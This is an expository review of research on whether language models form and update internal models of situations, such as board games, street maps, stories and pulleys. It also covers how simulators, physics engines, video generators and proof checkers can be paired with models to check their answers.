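Written reasoning counts as simulation only if the text describes a situation, each step follows from the state before it, and the answer comes from the final state. The lines about the coin and the cups can meet all three conditions. A list of reasons for walking to the car wash meets none of them, however long. Algebra can be excellent reasoning without being a simulation.

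Models sometimes meet the other conditions but fail the last one. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model, usually a small one, made an error while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. The people who tilted the imagined glasses correctly but still answered the question wrongly made much the same mistake.

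One way to test whether the answer depends on the steps is to change a line, for instance by moving the coin to another cup, and see whether the later lines and the answer also change. If they do, the model is using its text, but it may still be following a verbal pattern. A model that merely alternates two words along the row of gears would pass, because reversing one line would reverse all the lines after it. To expose this, a tester would have to change the situation itself, such as by bending the row into a ring.

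## Whether language models build and run models of situations

A tester can read and edit the steps that a language model writes. But a model might also keep track of a situation in its internal activity without writing anything down, and researchers have several ways to look for this.

### Three claims

In a short story, Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden. The football is now in the garden, although this is never stated. Saying that a language model "has a model" of this story could mean any of three things.

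| Claim | In the story | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes facts about the situation | Its internal activity contains the football's location | A probe can read the location |
| It updates them as events unfold | The location changes when Mary walks, and stays the same if she later leaves without the ball | A probe gives the right location after every sentence |
| Its answers depend on them | The network uses this record to say where the football is | Changing the record changes the answer to match |

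Establishing the third claim requires an intervention, in which researchers directly alter the network's internal activity. Probes aren't enough, because a network may contain information it never uses.

Behaviour on new cases tests all three claims at once. Success is good evidence for them if no shortcut would give the same answers, but failure doesn't show what went wrong. A model that wrongly places the football in the kitchen may have failed to record that Mary was holding it, or it may have recorded this and then not used it.

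### A board game

Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line, so one move can change many squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. The network, called Othello-GPT, only had to predict legal moves, not good ones (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

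Researchers found an internal record of the board in a network trained on the game Othello. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that this record supported the network's predictions even for positions that no real game can reach. Memorised games can't explain those predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models they trained on the game, and recovered the board layout from the models' internal features with up to 99% accuracy.

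Othello is a favourable case for all three claims. The list of moves completely determines the board, and the network has to repeatedly predict legal moves, which depend on the whole board.

### A map of Manhattan

A program can choose legal moves without using any information about the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

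Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were legal. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes had flyovers that don't exist and streets with impossible orientations. The networks also performed much worse when the taxi was forced to take detours. In another test, the networks should have allowed the same onward journeys after any two routes to the same intersection, but they often didn't. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were far from having learned the street map.

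*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internal activity of the most accurate of these networks and found a faithful map. For 99.4% of intersections, the internal record implied exactly the legal turns. The network also used this map. When the researchers changed the taxi's recorded position to an intersection next to its destination, the network could choose the turn that would have completed the journey from there. A separate "goal compass" recorded the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

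The errors occurred because the network lost track of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their records overlap. The signal for the current position weakens when the taxi has made 60 or more turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. The network may then use the record of another intersection and choose a turn that would be legal there. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these errors.

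So this network encodes the map and uses it, but its updating becomes unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. It made an illegal turn on about a quarter of the rides with forced detours. The test with two routes was misleading, however. In all 94 of the failed pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network had correctly recorded that both routes ended at the same intersection. Behaviour, whether good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about whether a network has a model.

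A network can also predict how things move without modelling what causes the motion. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When the researchers had it predict the forces on the planets, the results followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. Such a network might be good at checking where Mars will be next month, but there is little reason to trust its predictions about what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy.

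### Following a story

Each of these networks learned one narrow subject. There is weaker evidence that language models trained on ordinary text update their representation of a situation step by step.

In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B stories like the one about Mary, with four people, three objects and six rooms. Liu then tried to use a probe to read each object's location from the network's activity at the end of every sentence. The result depended heavily on how much help the probe was given.

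| How the location was read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A simple probe for each object's location | 42.0% |
| Separate probes for people's locations and who holds what, combined by a rule | 46.2% |
| The same, plus a general tendency for things to stay as they were | 67.4% |
| The same, but with changes that depend on the current sentence | 98.1% |

Under the rule, a held object is wherever its holder is, and an object stays where someone puts it down. In the last row, the network may only need to encode that Mary has just walked to the garden. The added machinery can store the fact that she has the football and work out that it moved with her. The 98.1% therefore shows that the network encodes the events well, but not that it keeps track of their results. The 42.0% doesn't show that the network fails to keep track of them, because the information could be in a part of the network that Liu didn't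 examine.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested updating more directly. They gave models a description of seven boxes, then instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" and a question about one box. If a model updated the whole situation as it read, a probe at the end should have found every object. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes were right less than 30% of the time about the objects in the description. Probes for the contents of the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model apparently gathered the relevant information only after it reached the question.

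It also handled removals crudely. The word "remove" put a kind of tag on the object, which made the model less likely to list that object in any box. This works as long as each object exists only once and never comes back. Tang and colleagues predicted that if either condition failed, the model would leave out objects it should name, and they tested three such cases on two models.

| Case | CodeLlama-13B omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B omits the object |
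|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first case is unfair, because someone who says to remove the hat from the wrong box may want it removed. The other two are clear errors. When the researchers erased the tag in the cases with two pills, the missing pill reappeared about three quarters of the time, so the tag caused most of those errors.

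The tag is an association, because the word "remove" suppresses the object's name without any model of the boxes. But the larger language model almost never made the mistake with the peach. Both language models are also old now, and they had to answer without writing out any steps.

Drożdż and Heilbron are more optimistic. They tested 48 people and a range of language models on short, natural stories in which characters move objects around. When people had to name an object's final location, their accuracy fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for those with three objects. A model with 410 million parameters, small by current standards, did about as well as people when it had to choose between locations. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no errors, however complex the story. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words hardly changed the results, so the models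 weren't relying on where such objects usually are.

The comparison somewhat favors the models, because people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer, whereas a language model can draw on every word of the text while it answers. Each question is also about one object, so a model could do well even if it gathered information only when it read the question. These results show that models can work out where an object ended up, but not that they followed the whole scene as it changed.

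### Pulleys

Problems about machines are a harder test because they depend on how the parts act on one another. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, adapted the pulley problems that Hegarty and others had used with people. They asked language models for a system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 4, lifting 100 kilograms takes the force needed to hold 25 kilograms, but raising the weight by one metre means pulling four metres of rope.

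The models received only the code for drawing each diagram. In the first study, four models each estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 systems, five times per system. The true values ranged from 1 to 5, so random guesses in that range would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4o was right 26.1% of the time, and the other three between 23.1% and 23.7%. These results are slightly but reliably better than guessing.

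The models seemed to be counting pulleys, since the number of pulleys predicted their estimates better than anything else. More pulleys often mean a greater mechanical advantage, but a pulley that only redirects the rope adds nothing, and the researchers included some of those. Once they accounted for the number of pulleys and other visible features, a greater true mechanical advantage went with higher estimates only for GPT-4o, and even there the number of pulleys had more than three times the effect. The models did largely ignore irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling, so they had picked out a sensible cue.

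In the second study, the models compared a working system with one whose parts were randomly placed. They chose the working system 80.7% of the time, with an average F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines the share of right cases a model finds with the share of its choices that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The models' explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 justified one correct choice by claiming that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

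The third study removed the easy clue of a jumbled layout. Both systems now looked properly connected, but in one, pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. Only two of the models were still available in a suitable form. GPT-4o was right 55.3% of the time (F1 score 0.46) and Claude 3 Opus 46.3% (F1 score 0.38). GPT-4o probably did better than guessing only by chance, because it didn't tend to get the same pairs right when the researchers swapped left and right.

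A person who traced the rope from the hand to the weight would notice that it did no work. These models apparently represented roughly what a pulley system looks like but didn't trace the force through it. However, they may have failed earlier, when turning a list of coordinates into a layout. The question also implied that both systems worked. Robertson and Wolff didn't test people on the same code. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

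### Umbrellas made of letters

A capital D turned 90 degrees to the left, with a capital J attached to the bottom, looks like an umbrella. Psychologists have used such puzzles since the 1980s to test mental imagery, on the assumption that people can solve them only by picturing the shapes.

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models 60 of these puzzles, 48 of them new, and had 100 people each try 15. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how well it described the final shape.

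| | Average score |
|---|---|
| People | 2.85 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |

GPT-5 with high reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro clearly beat the people. The paper reports the same for o3, but o3's lead misses the stricter threshold that McCarty and Morales set to account for multiple comparisons. Most other models did worse than people, and the freely downloadable ones did especially badly.

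GPT-5's score rose steadily with more written reasoning, which suggests that the text partly substituted for picturing the shapes. Having o3 generate an image at each step lowered its score to 2.77, possibly because the image generator drew the shapes badly.

McCarty and Morales argue that the same few shapes could make many objects, and that some of their new puzzles are very unusual, such as a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a D and a line. That makes it unlikely that a model is purely guessing, for example by answering "umbrella" because a dome and a J-shaped hook go with umbrellas. A paired test, with the same shapes arranged differently, would be more convincing. If the J goes on top of the dome, the shape is no longer an umbrella, and a model that still says "umbrella" isn't following the arrangement.

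The letter and pulley results are compatible. The models that beat people on the letter task are newer and wrote long reasoning, and each instruction in that task specifies exactly what changes. With a pulley system, the model has to work out which parts move which others.

### The room from another angle

In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. The easiest questions asked for single facts about objects. Harder ones involved changing the viewpoint (if a lamp is on your left and you turn around, it is on your right), following events, or writing out the whole layout as a structured list.

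Models scored much lower on the viewpoint questions than on single facts. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on single facts and about 23% on viewpoint questions. Whenever a model did reasonably well on the facts in a language, its viewpoint score in that language was less than half as high.

Pan and colleagues see this as the boundary between recalling a scene and constructing one. But scores partly recovered on the questions that required more construction. GPT-4o scored 32% on viewpoint questions in English, 52% on questions about following events, and 93% on writing out layouts. Partial credit on the layout questions explains some of the difference. Still, changing the viewpoint seems to be the main difficulty, rather than building a layout in general.

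Written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint score from about 10% to 43% but lowered the score of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by about 16 points.

The researchers also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. They scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages and averaged 41% on the questions about following events. Pan and colleagues conclude that long descriptions in plain text overload working memory, in people as well as models. The zero probably understates people's ability, since they change viewpoints all the time in everyday life. Some may have given up, and skipped questions counted as wrong. Because people scored zero on the viewpoint questions, those questions can't show that language models lack an ability people have.

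### Does simulation need a body?

Some researchers doubt that a language model could ever build models of situations from text alone. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, argue that the brain's language system understands only shallowly. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence, and people with severe damage to it can still reason about the world. They propose that to understand a story deeply, the brain has to pass information from the language system to other systems, which build models of minds, objects and places.

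The best evidence comes from a brain region that specialises in thinking about what others believe, which also becomes active when people read about someone's beliefs. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that there is strong evidence for very few other brain systems, and that some studies have found no such effect.

Their proposal is about brains, and it doesn't rule out situation models in a language model. They compare early models such as GPT-2 to the brain's language system alone. They think the closest match to the whole brain is a language model with added parts, such as a physics engine. But they note that models trained only on text can develop specialised parts of their own. Similarly, the networks that learned Othello and Manhattan weren't given a board or a map.

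*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) argues that language models lack the bodily experience that constrains human imagination. In its account, people imagining a physical event draw on experience of seeing and moving, which limits what they can imagine happening. A language model works with words and symbols, so nothing stops it from drifting into impossible states or exploring two lines of reasoning that contradict each other. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. Its main example of simulation in language models is a method for searching through possible solutions. That method raised GPT-4's success at an arithmetic game from 4% to 74%, but the game has no physical situation to simulate.

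*Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) offers some data on the same side. The researchers compared how people and six language models rated the vividness of imagined scenes. People's ratings formed similar patterns in different countries, with related scenes grouped together, but the models' ratings mostly didn't. The researchers suggest that the human pattern comes from memories of bodily experience. Even if they are right, a model could fail to imitate people's reports of vividness and still work out correctly where the football is.

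McCarty and Morales think the models solved the letter puzzles by manipulating text, which would mean the task doesn't require mental pictures. One of their 100 human participants reported having no mental imagery and got the fifth-highest score. Another explanation they consider is that imagining how things look and imagining how they are arranged are separate abilities. A language model, or a person without mental pictures, might have only the second, which would be enough to solve the umbrella puzzle.

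Craik required only that a model's parts relate to one another as the real ones do, so by his standard the format shouldn't matter. The argument that simulation needs a body is stronger when the relevant knowledge is hard to put into words. People who tilted an imagined glass got the angle right without being able to explain it, and a language model has no sense of movement to use. But the same sense misled people who held a weighted glass, while anyone who knew the formula for the angle could have ignored the weight.

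## Adding a simulator or exact checker to a language model

When a language model can't reliably follow a situation, another program can track it and determine which of the model's suggested answers to accept.

### Propose, translate, run

A language model proposes an answer. A translator, often another language model, turns the question and the answer into a formal description that a computer can process, and a simulator or checker runs this description. If the result breaks a condition, the system rejects the answer and the language model tries again.

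Suppose the model's answer is to walk to the car wash. The translator records where the man and the car are, and that the car has to end up at the car wash. It also records that walking moves only the man and driving moves both.

| | Man | Car | Car at the car wash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Home | Home | No |
| After walking | Car wash | Home | No |
| After driving | Car wash | Car wash | Yes |

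The program rejects "walk" at any distance because distance isn't part of the condition. If the translator instead records that the car is already at the car wash, the same program accepts walking. The answer correctly depends on where the car is, but only if the translator included the car.

### Daniel, Mary and the apple

Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) used this procedure with GPT-3 in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. In one story, Daniel goes to the garden, Mary travels to the office, and Daniel grabs an apple. Two possible next sentences are "Daniel went to the patio" and "Mary dropped the apple there". Both sound natural, but the second contradicts the story because Mary doesn't have the apple.

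After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 also translates the two sentences into the commands go(Daniel, patio) and drop(Mary, apple). A small program has recorded that Daniel is holding the apple. It accepts the first command and moves Daniel and the apple to the patio. It rejects the second because Mary doesn't have the apple, so GPT-3 has to write another sentence.

The researchers wrote the program's rules by hand. A person or object can be in only one place, an object can have only one holder, and nobody can pick up something in another room. When GPT-3 wrote 50 stories this way, the program rejected 53.1% of its sentences, and every story needed at least one replacement.

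The researchers then asked 200 questions about where objects were at the end of such stories.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 29.0% |
| GPT-3 plus a network that scores its answers | 32.5% |
| GPT-3 translating for the small program | 100% |

The scoring network was trained on pairs of sentences to predict whether one follows from the other. It picked the best of ten answers from GPT-3, without keeping an explicit record of who held what. Adding this second text-trained network helped very little, whereas adding an explicit model of the situation removed every error. This comparison bears on whether a system without simulation can tell when an association is misleading.

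A judge model trained on text similar to the language model's may accept the same wrong answers. Its approval is then little evidence that an answer is correct, as is agreement from a simulation that only copies the quick answer.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. The scoring network could only choose among GPT-3's answers, while the small program computed the answer itself and used GPT-3 only to translate. The stories also came from another program, and their world was simple enough for a few rules to cover.

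A second experiment by Nye and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it gave two judges the same job. A language model wrote stories about families, and a judge rejected sentences that contradicted earlier ones. One judge was a network like the one above, and the other was Z3, a solver that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true. For example, if Robert is Marie's husband and Allan is her son, Z3 rejects a sentence that calls Robert Allan's uncle.

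Eighty people then chose between rejected sentences and their replacements. When Z3 checked the sentences, people preferred the replacement 84% of the time for one set of stories and 79% for another. When the network checked them, the rates were 51% and 58%, neither reliably better than chance. The stories were still set in a narrow world, but people had written the originals in ordinary language.

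The procedure also depends on the quality of the proposals. In a third experiment, a network had to turn instructions such as "walk to the big square" into moves on a grid. A simulator ran up to 50 proposed routes and accepted one that reached the predicted target. Accuracy on an ordinary test rose from 57.2% to 74.7%, but on instructions that required a new direction it stayed practically at zero. If each proposal is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent proposals is right is

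1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A checker can only select from the answers that the model proposes. If each of 50 independent proposals has probability *p* of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 92% when *p* is 5%, but zero when *p* is zero.

### Physics engines and other programs

*Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) connects language models to a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move. In one example, the question is which of two baseballs lands first if one is heavier. A small language model turns the question into code that gives the heavier ball a mass of 10 and the other a mass of 1. The engine simulates the drop, and another program turns the result into a hint that the balls land together. GPT-3 then answers the question with the hint in its prompt.

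The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on about 3,900 such questions, with and without five worked examples.

| What GPT-3 received | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| The simulation's result | 51.9% | 84.2% |
| A result about the wrong property | 30.4% | 54.3% |
| An incorrect result | 24.6% | 39.6% |

The gains are large, but the test's correct answers came from the same kind of engine, so the hint gave GPT-3 nearly everything it needed. The experiment therefore tests whether GPT-3 could use a result more than whether the simulation was realistic. Without examples, GPT-3 still got nearly half the questions wrong, even when given the correct result. A version trained to follow instructions reached 99.1% with the hint and five examples. Incorrect results eliminated the benefit, which suggests that GPT-3 had little ability to recognise a bad simulation.

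The form of a simulator's output also affects how well a language model can reason about it. A physics engine's raw output may be thousands of positions, one for each object at each moment. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that language models reason better about events, such as a ball hitting a wall, than about raw states. Its method learns code that detects such events in the output, so the language model can reason about them instead of the positions.

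A language model can also write its own simulator as a short program. For the row of gears, the program could start with gear 1 and reverse the direction at each contact. The computer won't lose count, even with 10,000 gears. But if the gears form a ring and the program leaves out the contact between the last gear and the first, it will report a direction for every gear even when the ring can't turn.

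Translation is harder when the situation comes from a video. *PhysMind* (2026) describes a system that turns a video into a scene a physics program can run. This might be worthwhile because, in the paper's tests, the large vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B did no better than random guessing on questions about friction, mass and bouncing. Both were right 48.96% of the time.

### Generated images and video

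Someone has to write a physics engine's rules. Other systems use a learned world model, a network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. Some of these networks generate video, so they can "simulate" scenes that nobody has described in code.

Evidence is mixed on whether generated pictures improve answers. McCarty and Morales found that drawing each step made o3 worse at the letter puzzles. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, suspected that the benefit depends on the task. They trained BAGEL, a model that can produce both text and images, to reason either in words alone or with generated pictures between the written steps.

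Generating pictures helped the model with folding paper, tracking a bouncing ball, moving objects around a scene and imagining a stack of cubes from another side. With the cubes, the model's written descriptions of the new view were almost never accurate, while more than half of its pictures had the right shape. For paper folding, the model with pictures needed less than a quarter as much training data to do as well as it did without them.

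Pictures gave no clear advantage on mazes or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. These puzzles require tracking only one or two positions, which is easy to do in words. In the mazes, a probe could read the current position from BAGEL's internal activity even when the written steps left it out. So pictures seem to help when words record the situation poorly. The experiments used one fairly small model, specially trained for each task, so they don't show how much a leading model would gain from drawing.

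*World Models Meet Language Models* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairing a model with a separate video generator. The model saw one picture of a puzzle or a real scene and answered a multiple-choice question about what would happen next. It could have the generator make a video of a possible future.

| System | Puzzles | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no video | 45.9% | 48.2% |
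| Gemini 3 Flash, video available | 47.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no video | 33.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, video available | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on worked examples of using video | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, also trained to judge when video helps | 72.3% | 70.4% |

Access to the generator alone made almost no difference. The generated videos often looked plausible but showed the wrong outcome. Full training taught Qwen to decide whether to request a video, whether to accept it and how much weight to give it. The trained model accepted 92.3% of good videos but only 9.0% of badly corrupted ones. Removing the step that checks each video lowered accuracy to 65.3% on the puzzles and 64.8% on the real scenes.

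This is the best recent evidence that generated video can help. But the main comparisons don't include the fully trained model with video switched off, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar questions. The comparisons do show that a model has to learn when not to rely on this kind of simulator.

A learned world model can also predict states in words. *From Word to World* (2026) reports that using such a model to check actions before taking them improved GPT-4o's results by 5.5% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The benefit depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the relevant behaviour the world model's training data covered.

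### Simulating what people believe

Some outcomes depend on what people believe. If someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she isn't looking, she will look for it where she left it, but a simulation that tracks only objects predicts that she will go to the cabinet.

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) describes MENTIS, a system that tracks both objects and beliefs. It records the situation, works out what the chosen character can see and know, and predicts how each of six possible actions would change both the scene and people's thoughts. It then scores the results, and a fixed rule picks the action with the best score. The researchers tested eight language models on 448 scenes, asking what a character would most likely do next. The table gives the average F1 score as a percentage.

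| What the system does | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sees only the six options | 31.3 |
| Reads the scene and answers directly | 63.3 |
| Reasons in writing first | 74.6 |
| Reasons six times and takes the majority answer | 77.9 |
| Writes free notes about the situation first | 80.3 |
| Fills in a structured record of the situation | 82.6 |
| Uses the full MENTIS procedure | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

Every model did better at each stage. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full procedure beat direct answers by 26.4 points on scenes about relationships between people, but by only 14.0 on scenes about objects. The weakest model with the full procedure also beat the strongest model's majority vote, so repeating ordinary reasoning doesn't provide the same benefit.

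However, the gain from simulation alone is uncertain. The last stage adds 5.3 points, but it introduces the character's viewpoint, the simulated outcomes and the scoring together. MENTIS also uses a language model rather than an outside simulator to predict each outcome, so the simulation may repeat the model's misleading associations about how people behave. The results are better evidence for writing down the situation in an organised way than for an independent check.

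Fei and Zhao also replaced parts of GPT-5.6 Sol's work with correct versions written by people. The model scored 90.7 without any replacements. Correct predictions of what each action would change raised the score by 3.5 points, the largest gain from any single replacement, while a correct description of the starting situation raised it by 2.8. Even a recent model therefore lost more points through errors in predicting the effects of actions than through errors in describing the starting situation.

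### Look-ahead in games

Game-playing programs have combined quick judgments with simulation for years. In AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, a neural network looks at the board and gives each move a probability. This is its quick policy. The program then tries out sequences of moves in an exact copy of the game and keeps track of how well each first move turns out. In a common version of the method, it next explores the move with the highest value of

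*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the quick policy's probability, *N* is the total number of tries, *n* is the number of tries for this move, and *c* controls how much to explore.

Suppose a chess program can capture a queen or make a quiet move. The quick policy gives the capture 0.8 and the quiet move 0.2. After 16 tries, 15 of them for the capture, the capture averages only 0.2 because it often gets the program checkmated. The quiet move has a result of 0.6 from its single try. With *c* = 1, the capture's value is 0.2 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.4, and the quiet move's is 0.6 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 1.0. The program explores the quiet move next, and if the results continue like this, it will eventually choose that move.

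The search doesn't need to recognise the capture as a trap beforehand, since it looks ahead on ordinary moves too. But the quick policy still influences which moves the search explores. If the quiet move had a probability of zero and had never been tried, its value would be zero and the program would keep exploring the capture. Training can improve the quick policy by making the network imitate the moves the search preferred. People do something similar when they imagine gears turning until they notice the rule.

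Language models can use the same kind of search as chess programs. Fei and Zhao describe a method called RAP in which a language model both suggests actions and predicts the resulting states, while a search compares possible paths. However, RAP relies on the language model's predictions, whereas a chess program has the exact rules of chess. When those predictions are wrong, looking further ahead can make a bad plan seem better.

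### Proof checkers

A proof can cover every case, including those a simulator hasn't run. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a program that checks whether each step follows from the accepted rules. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds or who wrote it. Lean now confirms AI-found proofs of major results, so mathematicians can trust that a proof is correct without trusting the model that produced it.

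A proof checker such as Lean is especially useful for a system that makes plausible mistakes. Finding a proof can take insight, luck and a lot of searching, but the check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. Lean will reject every wrong proof a language model proposes, even if there are thousands.

Lean checks the formal statement, however, and doesn't check whether that statement matches the intended meaning. Suppose a model makes the usual mistake while translating the bat-and-ball puzzle, and writes "the bat costs 100 cents, and the bat and ball together cost 110 cents". Lean will correctly confirm that the ball costs 10 cents under that statement, though this is the wrong answer to the original puzzle.

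A statement can also be true but useless because nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, Lean could prove that if five gears in a closed ring all turn opposite to their neighbours, then every gear turns clockwise. This is true only because five gears in a ring can't all turn that way, and it would be equally true with "anticlockwise". So a person still has to read the statement and its definitions, although that is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

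Everyday claims are harder to formalise than mathematical ones. Lean could prove that walking leaves the car at home if someone supplies the premise that a car moves only when somebody drives it. But it can't establish that premise or rule out exceptions, such as a tow truck moving the car.

### Where the procedure breaks

Translation errors affect simulators as well as proof checkers. When Liu and colleagues used a smaller model to write the physics code, GPT-3's accuracy with no examples fell from 51.9% to 48.3%. The code followed known templates, so translating ordinary questions is probably harder. A mistake in translation can be harder to notice than a mistake in a written sentence, because the resulting program still runs without errors.

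A translator may leave out something important. Fei and Zhao tested the effect of such omissions by removing either the physical or the mental part of the situation from MENTIS. The average score fell from 87.9 to 71.4 without the physical part and to 75.8 without the mental part. Ordinary written reasoning scored 74.6, so simulating only part of the situation could be worse than using no separate simulation.

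The rules inside a simulator can be wrong too. The checker for family stories treats a sibling's sibling as a sibling. This fails if Anna and Ben share only a mother and Ben and Carl share only a father, because Anna and Carl then have no parent in common. The checker would reject a true story about this family. People can see such an error in hand-written rules, but the equivalent error in a video generator is hard to find.

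The amount of computation required varies widely. The physics engine in *Mind's Eye* could simulate 100 two-second collisions in 0.67 seconds. MENTIS needs a physical and a mental prediction for each of six actions, or 12 predictions per question. Generating video is slower still. Zhou and colleagues found that a better video generator raised accuracy slightly but took substantially longer. Their trained model called the generator for only 42.5% of questions and was more accurate than a version that called it for every question.

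Language models have difficulty deciding when to run a simulation. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the option of trying actions in an exact copy of their environment. The tasks included crossing a grid without falling into holes and moving objects with a robot arm. Because the copy was exact, translation and dynamics were hardly an issue, but six of the nine models still did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Two did slightly better and one did the same.

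Some models hardly used it. GPT-5 ran a simulation in about 21% of these tasks and in none of a separate set of questions about pictures. Llama 4 Maverick ran one in nearly every task, but its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring models to simulate before acting made results even worse. Models that ran many simulations often repeated themselves or kept changing their plans, although harder tasks may also have prompted more simulations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

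Qian and colleagues also found that models tended to use a simulator to confirm an answer they already had. With generated pictures, this could reinforce a mistake, just as imagining the walk to the car wash seems to confirm the answer "walk". The researchers suggest proposing several answers, simulating each and comparing the results. In the car wash example, the model would check where the car is after the man walks and where it is after he drives.

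## Whether a misleading association can be detected without simulation

Simulating every question would take a lot of time and computation, and the models that Qian and colleagues tested were bad at choosing when to do it. A system could avoid most of that computation if it could tell beforehand which of its quick answers rest on a misleading association, but a simple argument suggests that it can't tell.

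### Two questions that look alike

Suppose a system uses only two features of a question about a trip, the distance and the destination. One man wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and another wants to buy a gift card there. Both features are the same in the two questions, so the system gives both men the same answer. It also has the same confidence in both answers, because it works out its confidence from the same features. If φ(*x*) stands for the features the system uses in question *x*, and *c* is any formula that turns features into confidence, then

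φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) implies *c*(φ(*x*)) = *c*(φ(*x*′))

A cleverer formula doesn't help, and neither does a second detector that receives only the same features.

Good calibration doesn't help either. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 short trips, "walk" is right 980 times, so a system that always answers "walk" with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same for every trip, so it can't be used to identify the 20 wrong answers.

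Language models sometimes treat a changed question like the original it resembles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes a test of 11 models on well-known puzzles and on altered versions, most of them made trivially easy. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered versions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds a control in which the altered puzzles also had a new setting and no longer sounded like the originals. Every model then did better, so the resemblance had caused at least some of the errors.

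### When the association is strong

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested how the strength of an association affects error detection. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, an employer and other details, and linked surnames to these details. The strength of the link was ρ, the probability that the surname determined a detail. Otherwise, the detail was random. They trained small language models on half of these people and used the other half for testing.

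When there was no link, some standard methods could detect a model's made-up answers, but most of them failed when the link was strong (ρ = 0.9), whether they measured the model's uncertainty or probed its internal activity. Training models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well with a strong link, and larger models did no better.

The researchers found a similar pattern in existing models, including GPT-5. They counted how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often they appeared together, the more confident and consistent the models' answers were, even when wrong. In two open-weight models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest links.

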